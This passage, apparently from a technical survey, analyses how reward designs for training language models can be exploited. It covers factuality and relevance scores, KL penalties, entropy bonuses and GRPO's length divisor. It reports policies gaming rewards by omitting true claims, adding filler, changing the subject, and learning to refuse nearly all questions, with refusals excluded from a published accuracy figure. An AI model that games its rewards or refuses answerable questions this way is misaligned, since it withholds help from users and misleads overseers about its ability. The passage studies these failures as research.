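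Most of the published gains from learned step rewards come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have tested whether these gains hold at DeepSeek's scale when outcome-only training gets the same extra computing time.

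## Sentence-level rewards for factuality and relevance

Biographies and explanations have no answer that a program can verify. The designer has to build the whole reward from judgements about parts of the text, so the reward includes no exact check to offset a loophole in how those judgements are combined.

Most factuality scorers use a language model to break the answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. For each claim, the scorer retrieves documents from Wikipedia or a web search, and a model judges whether the documents support it. The share of supported claims is the factual precision. FActScore, which was built for biographies, and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, both work this way. Other rewards skip the extraction and judge each sentence as a whole.

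*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support. A policy trained on these labels therefore earns more reward by choosing well-documented facts over obscure ones, even if it would state both correctly.

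### What each scoring rule rewards

Suppose an answer has four sentences with two claims each. Two of the eight claims are false, in different sentences, and a sentence passes only if all its claims are true. The table shows the reward under four rules, which add 1 for each sentence that passes, subtract 1 for each that fails, do both, or take the precision over claims. The trivial sentences contain one claim each, such as "She was a person".

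| Edit | Add for passes | Subtract for failures | Both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Split every sentence in two | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Delete the two faulty sentences | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Add four trivial sentences | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Keep only one true claim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Suppose an answer has four sentences of two claims each, and two of the sentences contain one false claim each. If the rule only adds a point for each sentence without a false claim, splitting every sentence in two triples the reward, because each sound sentence counts twice and the true half of each faulty sentence also earns a point. If the rule only subtracts a point for each faulty sentence, no answer can score higher than an empty one, and the policy can halve the penalty by moving both false claims into the same sentence. Precision, the share of claims that are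 true, doesn't depend on sentence boundaries as long as the scorer extracts the same claims. But the policy can raise it by dropping the faulty sentences, which also removes their two true claims, or by adding trivial true claims.

Precision is $S/T$ for an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$. As with averaged step scores, adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim's chance of being true is above the current precision. Adding a claim that is 70% likely to be true therefore lowers the expected precision of an answer that is at 0.75. Dropping a doubtful claim raises the expected precision, which also raises the probability of being true that each remaining claim needs to be worth including, so the policy does best with a few claims it is certain of.

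### Three reward models for one answer

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) splits the reward for long answers among three reward models. The policy was T5-large, a small model by later standards, which answered ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Human annotators marked the errors in its answers, and each reward model learned to detect one kind of error.

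The relevance model scored sub-sentences, which were split automatically at commas and semicolons. It gave +1 to a sub-sentence with no irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and −1 otherwise. The factuality model similarly judged each sentence against the passages. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers in which one left out less than the other, gave one score to the finished answer. The policy was trained with PPO, using weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

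Wu and colleagues removed one of these rewards at a time but never trained on one alone. The table below shows the results. The reward models themselves produced the scores in the three columns before ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference answer.

| Rewards in training | Tokens per answer | Relevant sub-sentences (%) | Factual sentences (%) | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
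| None (starting model) | 96.7 | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.065 | 43.1 |
| All three | 101.8 | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.266 | 44.3 |
| Without relevance | 179.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.742 | 38.5 |
| Without factuality | 78.1 | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.177 | 43.2 |
| Without completeness | 93.9 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.123 | 43.6 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but its overlap with the reference answers fell below the starting model's, so the completeness model rewarded copying as if it were coverage. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered without using the passages and made up many facts. Removing the completeness reward had the mildest effect. The answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

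Raising only the relevance weight also shortened the answers. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, answers on the test set averaged 109.6, 98.7 and 74.9 tokens. The share of sentences that the factuality model accepted fell from 86.0% to 81.6% and then 76.0%, and the completeness score fell from 0.241 to 0.139 and then −0.231. Here, raising a penalty for irrelevance caused omission in a real training run.

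The reward weights may explain why the length changed so much. A true but irrelevant sentence copied from a passage gets 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight for each of its sub-sentences. At a weight of 0.2, a sentence with two sub-sentences still gets a net reward of 0.1. At 0.3 or 0.4, the net reward is positive only if the sentence has one sub-sentence. Wu and colleagues also excluded sentences whose only fault was irrelevance from the factuality model's training data, so during policy training that model scored a kind of sentence it had not been trained on.

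The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. In a sample of its errors, every disagreement with annotators concerned background information. The model can't reliably tell helpful context from filler, so giving its reward a large weight is risky.

The formula also rewards extra commas. A relevant sentence earns 0.3 for relevance without commas and 0.9 with two. Wu and colleagues measured length in tokens, which would not show whether a policy had learned to add commas. Nobody seems to have reported a policy that learned to split its sentences under a factuality or relevance reward, so this exploit is only inferred from the formula, whereas policies have split reasoning steps in training.

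In a separate experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues used a dense reward that a model cannot raise by splitting its sentences. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored the text after each sentence, and the sentence's reward was the score before it minus the score after it. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, so only the toxicity of the whole text counts. A single reward at the end lowered the average toxicity of the most toxic of four samples from 0.192 to 0.130, and the sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on long answers.

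For the question-answering task, human annotators compared the three-part reward with a single reward model trained on overall preferences. They rated the three-part version better on 30.5% of examples, worse on 24.5%, and the same on the rest.

### Training on a precision score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward built from VeriScore. They describe several ways a policy can exploit precision as a reward. For example, it can write much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. It can also change the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a policy in their early experiments identified him as an immigration attorney, claimed that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

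Their full reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu W$$

The middle term rewards detail. $W$, intended as a check on relevance, is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer and 0 otherwise. Each answer receives one total, but a policy can still raise it by changing how many claims it makes and which ones.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred a model's answer over the starting model's, so 50% means no change.

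| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision + detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision + relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

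The table supports the explanation that the answers became less relevant, but not that they became less detailed. With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the judge favored the answers less. Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined those answers and found that general, true statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both measures.

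The 1 in the denominator may explain why the answers did not shrink. With it, an answer consisting of one true claim earns 0.5, while an answer consisting of fifty true claims earns 0.98. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also slightly rewards length. They may have based their description of shorter answers on experiments with a different version of the reward.

A larger detail weight also encourages the policy to add less certain claims. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the precision term alone favours adding another claim only if its chance of being true is above 73%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this threshold drops to about 65%. This fits the last row, where the policy wrote more supported claims and more unsupported ones.

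The version with precision and relevance became their main result. However, it depends on a judge that compares whole answers, and the judge was the same Llama model they were training.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. For this method, they used a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The short training makes this a weak test of the published result. When they applied all five methods to the same Llama model, none improved substantially on the original model.

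Amatya and colleagues also looked for claims that were true but irrelevant, which they call filler. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one. They present this as reward hacking, but every method that wrote long answers had filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies. On biographies, the relevance filter removed about 1.1 supported claims per answer from the trained model and 1.4 from the untrained one. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, it removed 4.4 from the trained model and 4.0 from the untrained one. The reward would therefore favor filler, but their runs do not show that training produced more of it.

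The filter probably overestimates the amount of filler, because in the hand-checked sample its decisions were correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

### Leaving claims out and refusing to answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence of omission in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward for a long answer was 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and for too little information. They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the number of claims per answer and the share that were correct, before and after training. Multiplying the two gives the number of correct claims per answer.

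| Model and benchmark | Claims | Correct (%) | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2 → 94.0 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7 → 91.2 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1 → 27.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6 → 93.1 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
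| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

In five of the six rows, the model made fewer correct claims after training than before. On Facts Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, MiMo's answers lost seven correct claims each on average, and fewer than two wrong ones. The exception is Qwen on FActScore, where most of the starting model's claims were false and the trained model wrote less but made more correct claims.

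An all-or-nothing reward makes long answers risky. If each claim is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time and one with twenty claims earns it 36% of the time. The information penalty lowers the reward for a bare answer by 0.2, but the short answer still averages 0.57, against 0.36 for the long one. An answer with no claims also passes in the evaluation. If the training reward also passed it, it would earn 0.8, more than either.

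The trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and MiMo about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the short questions in the same training run, which taught the models when to refuse. The reward calculation also creates an incentive to refuse long questions.

For short questions, the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal determine when refusing is worthwhile. If these are $a$, $c$ and $b$, a policy that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering when

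$$p > \frac{b - c}{a - c}$$

Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal, so the policy should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 10%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, MiMo's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 45.9% while its wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 27.9%. The policy learned to refuse within the first 40 training steps, well before its accuracy improved. Refusal also depended on the prompt. For a model that had seen the instruction to admit ignorance in half of its training prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero when the test prompt omitted the instruction.

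KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal, so answering earns more than refusing on average only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Four of their runs ended with refusals on 97% to 100% of the questions. When they first trained the policy on worked examples and used a lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2% for all 150 steps. The incentive to refuse was the same in all these runs, so the starting policy and the learning rate determined how soon the policy learned to refuse.

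After training, the KnowRL model that its developers released refused most questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but its accuracy score excluded those refusals. On 500 questions, its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published gain. Refusals rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

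Very short answers don't always come from the reward, however. Amatya and colleagues also reproduced FAITH, and the average biography fell from 274 words to 3 during a supervised stage on short answers. PPO then left the length unchanged. These biographies had the highest precision of all the methods, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

### Rewarding coverage

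The simplest way to discourage omission is to compare the policy's answer with the starting model's. In one of two versions that Wang and colleagues tried, the policy earned a bonus if a judge found that its answer contained more information, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims hardly increased. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge still favored the policy's shorter answers because the starting model's contained so many false claims.

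The other version rewarded the ratio of the number of claims in the policy's answer to the number in the starting model's, capped at 1. The answers grew longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of the versions tested on all three long-answer benchmarks. This follows from the formula, which counts false claims as well as true ones. Counting only supported claims would remove the reward for false ones, though the paper does not include such a run.

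A designer can also fix the number of supported claims that an answer should contain. F1@K combines precision with a recall term, $\min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is that number. As long as $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

Suppose an answer makes $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and recall reaches its maximum at $K$ supported claims. While $S$ is below $K$, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if its chance of being true exceeds $S/(T+K)$. With 30 supported claims out of 40 and $K = 100$, this threshold is 21%, so the policy gains by adding claims that are probably false. With $K = 20$, recall is already at its maximum and the threshold is the answer's precision, 75%. The choice of $K$ therefore determines whether the policy guesses or leaves things out, and a value that suits one question will be wrong for another. Amatya and colleagues found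 that changing $K$ to the median of a different set of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

FactAlign (2024) trains on this score with $K = 100$. It labels an answer as desirable if the answer scores above the policy's own average, also labels single sentences, and learns from batches of stored answers instead of a running reward. Amatya and colleagues used 190 prompts to test the model that FactAlign's developers released. The model made 45.2 claims per answer, compared with 46.0 for its starting model, with 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. This is the best evidence here for requiring a set number of claims, because precision improved without omission.

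Their own attempt to retrain FactAlign on a smaller model, without the general-purpose data used in the original training, went worse. The average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, while the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401, as expected from a reward that sets a low bar for guesses.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed number with a checklist for each question. They sample eight answers from the starting model, extract the claims, keep those that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. The recall reward is the share of the checklist that the policy's answer states correctly. Because the checklist is fixed before training, the policy cannot raise this reward by splitting or repeating claims,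 or by adding trivial claims that the filter removed. Computing the reward also requires no web search during training. However, a correct fact missing from all eight samples earns no recall reward.

A precision reward accompanies the recall reward. It is the fraction of the checklist items mentioned in the answer that the answer gets right. In one checklist-only version, Li and colleagues gave recall a weight of 1/3 and precision 2/3. With a checklist of twenty facts, an answer that gets ten right and three wrong earns 0.679, while an answer that states one fact correctly and stops earns 0.683. A recall term therefore does not prevent omission if its weight is too small.

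Their full reward adds the average score from a model that estimates whether each claim is true. In one variant, this model scores only claims outside the checklist, and the score is 1 if there are none, so an answer without any claims gets full marks on that part. Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently gave up recall for precision, while their method best balanced the two across four benchmarks and models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

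None of these coverage rewards can tell an informative claim from an obvious one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, built a filter for this that sits between the extraction of claims and their verification. It selects a set of claims in which none implies another, which removes repetitions and paraphrases. Each claim's weight is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is a list of statements that hold for any subject of the same kind, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, so it adds almost nothing to the selection.

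The weights also affect how the filter splits claims. If every claim has the same weight, the filter splits them as finely as possible, because that gives it the most claims to select. With informativeness weights, it keeps a claim whole if the claim's probability is lower than the product of the probabilities of its parts.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on trivial biographies and, separately, on repetitive ones. The table compares the factual precision of the results with that of ordinary biographies from the same model.

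| Biographies | FActScore (%) | With Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Trivial claims | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Repeated claims | 78.0 | 21.9 |

The trivial and repetitive biographies came from supervised training and prompting, not from a policy that had learned to exploit the score. But the score can favor such text by a wide margin, so it fails the hand-editing test. The filter also lowered the precision of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%.

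Core still measures precision, so an answer with a single informative, true claim scores 100%. A designer would have to combine it with a coverage reward, for instance by computing F1@K with only the claims that Core selects counted in $S$ and $T$. Nobody seems to have trained a policy on such a reward. A policy trained on it could search for claims whose probability the filter's model underestimates.

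## KL penalties and entropy bonuses as per-token rewards

Step scores and factuality scores come from a model that evaluates the text, whereas the KL penalty and the entropy bonus are computed only from token probabilities. Pan and colleagues classify objectives with a KL penalty as token-level rewards. Neither the KL penalty nor the entropy bonus depends on whether the answer is correct, but both can change its length.

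### What a single token costs or earns

Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the text before token $t$. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, token $y_t$ receives

$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The expected value of this reward is never positive. The proof needs only the inequality $\ln u \le u - 1$, which holds for every positive $u$. Taking $u$ as the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, and summing over every possible next token $a$,

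$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \beta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)} \le \beta \sum_a \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\right] = 0$$

The last step holds because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The expected reward is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every token.

The KL penalty can still give a sampled token a positive reward. Suppose the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the policy has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first token's reward is −0.047 and the second's is 0.092, for an average of −0.019 under the policy. The policy can't keep getting a positive reward from the second token, because the reward shrinks as the token becomes more likely and reaches zero at a probability of 0.5. These positive rewards pull the policy back towards the reference.

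The entropy bonus pays $\alpha H_t$, where

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. It is zero if the policy is certain of the next token and positive otherwise, so unlike the KL penalty it never costs anything to write another token.

### How the payments add up

If a policy departs from the reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is 1.0 for a 200-token answer and 2.0 for a 400-token answer. When a right answer earns a reward of 5, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the extra 200 tokens raise the expected total reward only if they increase the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. When a right answer earns 1, the extra tokens can never raise it. As with copied steps, text that both models predict with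 near certainty adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty does little to stop a policy that gains from length for another reason.

The KL penalty also applies to ending an answer earlier than the reference model would, so it does not simply favour the shortest answer. If the reference model would stop at some point with a probability of 1% and the policy stops there almost every time, then with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty on the end-of-answer token alone is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46.

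In fact, a policy that balanced the reward and the penalty perfectly would show no length effect at all. With $R(x, y)$ for the rest of the answer's reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows because the objective for a prompt equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from $\pi^*$. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the odds that the reference gave them, whatever their lengths. A real policy never gets there. Its tokens share parameters, so learning one useful habit shifts probabilities elsewhere, and it pays for those shifts on every token it writes.

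Unlike the KL penalty, the entropy bonus doesn't keep the policy close to a reference model. At 0.01 per nat and an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token, 1,000 tokens earn a bonus of 3.0. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets 3.0 in total and a right one of 200 tokens gets 1.6, so the policy can gain by writing longer answers. It can also gain by writing less predictable text. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, and choosing among them uniformly at random has an entropy of 11.9 nats, which earns 0.119 per token. The bonus for nine random tokens is therefore larger than the reward for being right. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus gives equal probability to all answers with equal task rewards, and almost all possible answers are long and meaningless.

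### In the reward or in the loss

The amounts above build up because the bonus enters the return. The gradient of the expected total shows how:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \alpha H_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \alpha \nabla_\theta H_t\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \sum_{t' > t} \alpha H_{t'}\right]$$

When an entropy bonus is paid as a per-token reward, its gradient has two parts. The first spreads out the policy's distribution at each position in the answer. The second credits each token with the entropy of all later positions, so it reinforces tokens that lead to longer or less certain continuations. An entropy term in the loss contributes only the first part, usually averaged over the tokens, and an extra token then adds no reward.

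A common shortcut is to add $\alpha H_t$ to the reward as a plain number. This removes the part of the gradient that directly spreads out the current distribution, because $H_t$ is fixed before the policy chooses token $t$ and the baseline cancels it. The bonus still rewards long, uncertain answers. Using $-\alpha \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ as the reward for the sampled token restores the missing part, but the incentive for longer answers remains.

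If the KL penalty is moved into the loss as the plain log ratio averaged over sampled tokens, it has no effect on average, because the expected gradient of a log-probability is zero. GRPO's original formulation instead uses $u - 1 - \ln u$, where $u$ is again the reference's probability divided by the policy's. By the inequality in the proof, this is never negative, so it never rewards a token. Its average is the KL divergence, since $u$ averages 1.

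TRL, Hugging Face's training library, puts the KL penalty in the reward for PPO and in the loss for GRPO, as is usual. verl, another open-source library, has separate settings for KL penalties in the reward and in the loss, and its entropy coefficient acts on the loss. Switching between the two KL settings with the same coefficient therefore also changes the length incentive.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward is riskier under GRPO than under PPO, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, but three have a KL penalty of 1.0 and the longest has a penalty of 2.0. The longest gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. A smaller positive KL coefficient gives the same result.

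### What the KL penalty did to length

The best measurements come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each whole answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on long-form questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD), using TRL's PPO with the KL penalty in the reward. In one set of runs, they raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. In another, they replaced the reward model with $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which rewards only closeness to a target length $L$, and trained with and without the penalty. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

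| Setting | Before training | Reward model, 0.04 | Reward model, 0.12 | Target $L$ | Length reward, with penalty | Length reward, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 156 | 118 | 167 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 250 | 252 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 120 | 98 | 163 |

Tripling the KL coefficient nearly halved answer length on WebGPT and made no real difference on Stack or RLCD. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so there was little room for an effect. The length-only runs are easier to interpret because the reward is known exactly. On WebGPT and RLCD, the policy overshot the target length without the penalty and fell well short of it with the penalty. But in every run, the answers stayed longer than the starting model's. That fits a pull towards the length of the reference model's answers better than a general push towards short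 answers.

The stronger penalty also lowered answer quality. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of standard PPO in only 43% to 45% of comparisons, and training did not converge with larger coefficients. Singhal and colleagues identify the reward model as the main cause of the growth in length, which the KL penalty slowed. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

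These models and tasks are old, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on long reasoning with step scores.

### Entropy bonuses that ran away

Policies lose entropy during training because reinforcing successful tokens concentrates probability on them. *What Broke & Why* reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, after which its answers became so alike that it stopped learning. The agent's next two versions added an entropy bonus with a constant coefficient. A small coefficient did not stop the decline, and a large one turned the output into noise. The book concludes that no constant works because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training. It describes the bonus as a term in the reward, but its settings for a later run list an entropy coefficient among the policy-update options, so the bonus may have been in the loss.

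The usable range of entropy coefficients can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy rose uncontrollably at training step 40 when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with a coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. Putting the entropy bonus in the loss instead of the reward removes the reward for extra tokens, but it does not prevent this rise, because the term still flattens the distribution at every position.

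An entropy term can also lengthen answers. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and several entropy coefficients. Larger coefficients made answers longer, raised accuracy on a harder set of problems and lowered it on an easier one. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and length rose sharply. A likely reason for the added length is that a policy finishing an answer gives the end-of-answer marker a probability close to 1, and an entropy term lowers such probabilities. When the policy doesn't produce the marker, it continues writing.

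Longer answers alone don't prove exploitation. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) put entropy into the advantage, and on the harder problems its model's answers kept lengthening for more than 1,000 training steps, becoming longer than those from plain training or from training with an ordinary entropy term. This fits the idea that entropy lengthens answers more when it enters the advantage. But accuracy also improved, so at least some of the extra text was useful.

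Another explanation is the size of the vocabulary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, found that fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens typically have a probability above one in a million. Raising entropy means moving probability from those few to the rest. They also point out that an entropy term summed over an answer applies at every token, so its total pressure grows with length. With a coefficient of 0.05, one of their policies drifted towards a uniform distribution.

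They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.1% with the same bonus restricted to the likely tokens. The restricted bonus did better than the full-vocabulary one, as they predicted, but the difference is about one and a half problems on a thirty-problem test, and they did not repeat the training runs.

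Their theorem is weaker evidence than this experiment. It sums $|1 + \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)|$ over the unlikely tokens, which gives a very large number. But an entropy term changes a token's raw score by an amount proportional to $-\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,(\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + H)$, and the factor $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the change tiny for any one unlikely token. Only the combined effect on about 150,000 such tokens could matter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity does not measure the parameter update. They also trained on answers of at most 8,192 tokens, so their prediction that the problem grows with length is untested beyond that.

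### The length divisor in GRPO

A length incentive can arise even without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. GRPO's loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group, so it divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that this biases the update.

In a group of four answers with one right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing this by length gives every token −0.0029 in a 200-token answer and −0.0006 in a 1,000-token answer. A phrase that leads to a long wrong answer is therefore penalized a fifth as much per token as the opening of a short one. For right answers, dividing by length favours shorter ones, because each token gets a larger reward. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, the net effect favours longer answers.

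Padding a wrong answer therefore reduces the penalty on every token in it, even if no reward model scores the padding. According to Liu and colleagues, the analysis also applies when the return includes process rewards.

The original PPO objective sums over tokens without dividing by the length of the answer, but popular code adds this division. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO losses in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero and found it in all five. They suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

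Dr. GRPO corrects GRPO by dividing each answer's loss by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. It also no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gave extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Removing that division also avoids magnifying small differences in step scores or KL penalties.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but under Dr. GRPO they did not. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

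Other evidence is mixed:

- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and found that training on right and wrong answers together produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. This supports the half of the argument that concerns wrong answers.
- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias in GRPO minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within an update. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.
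- *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with the unbiased version and saw the same trends in performance. That experiment asked whether right or wrong answers teach more, so it says little about length.

*What Broke & Why* recommends the opposite of Dr. GRPO. To remove the length bias, it advises averaging the loss within each answer first and warns against dividing the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch. By the arithmetic above, averaging within each answer creates the bias. A batch-wide divisor is the same for every answer in the batch, so it comes close to Dr. GRPO's constant. Following the book's advice could worsen length growth.

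A constant divisor changes the size of the updates. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, a 500-token answer gets a sixth of the weight it had when divided by its own length, so the learning rate may need to change.

### Keeping the terms from paying for length

The simplest fix for an entropy bonus is to add it to the loss as an average over tokens and adjust its coefficient according to the measured entropy. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) starts with a coefficient of 0, raises it by 0.005 after every training step on which the entropy is below a target of 0.2, and lowers it again when entropy recovers. With this rule, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model mostly stayed above the target, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving.

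Independent results for that recipe are mixed. When Hu and colleagues compared it with plain GRPO, its average accuracy was 0.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.9 points higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.0 points higher on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also adapts the coefficient, and computes the entropy over a reduced set of tokens. With a constant coefficient, entropy and answer length grew uncontrollably. The adaptive coefficient kept both steady, but scores were similar. The evidence that adaptive coefficients improve stability is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

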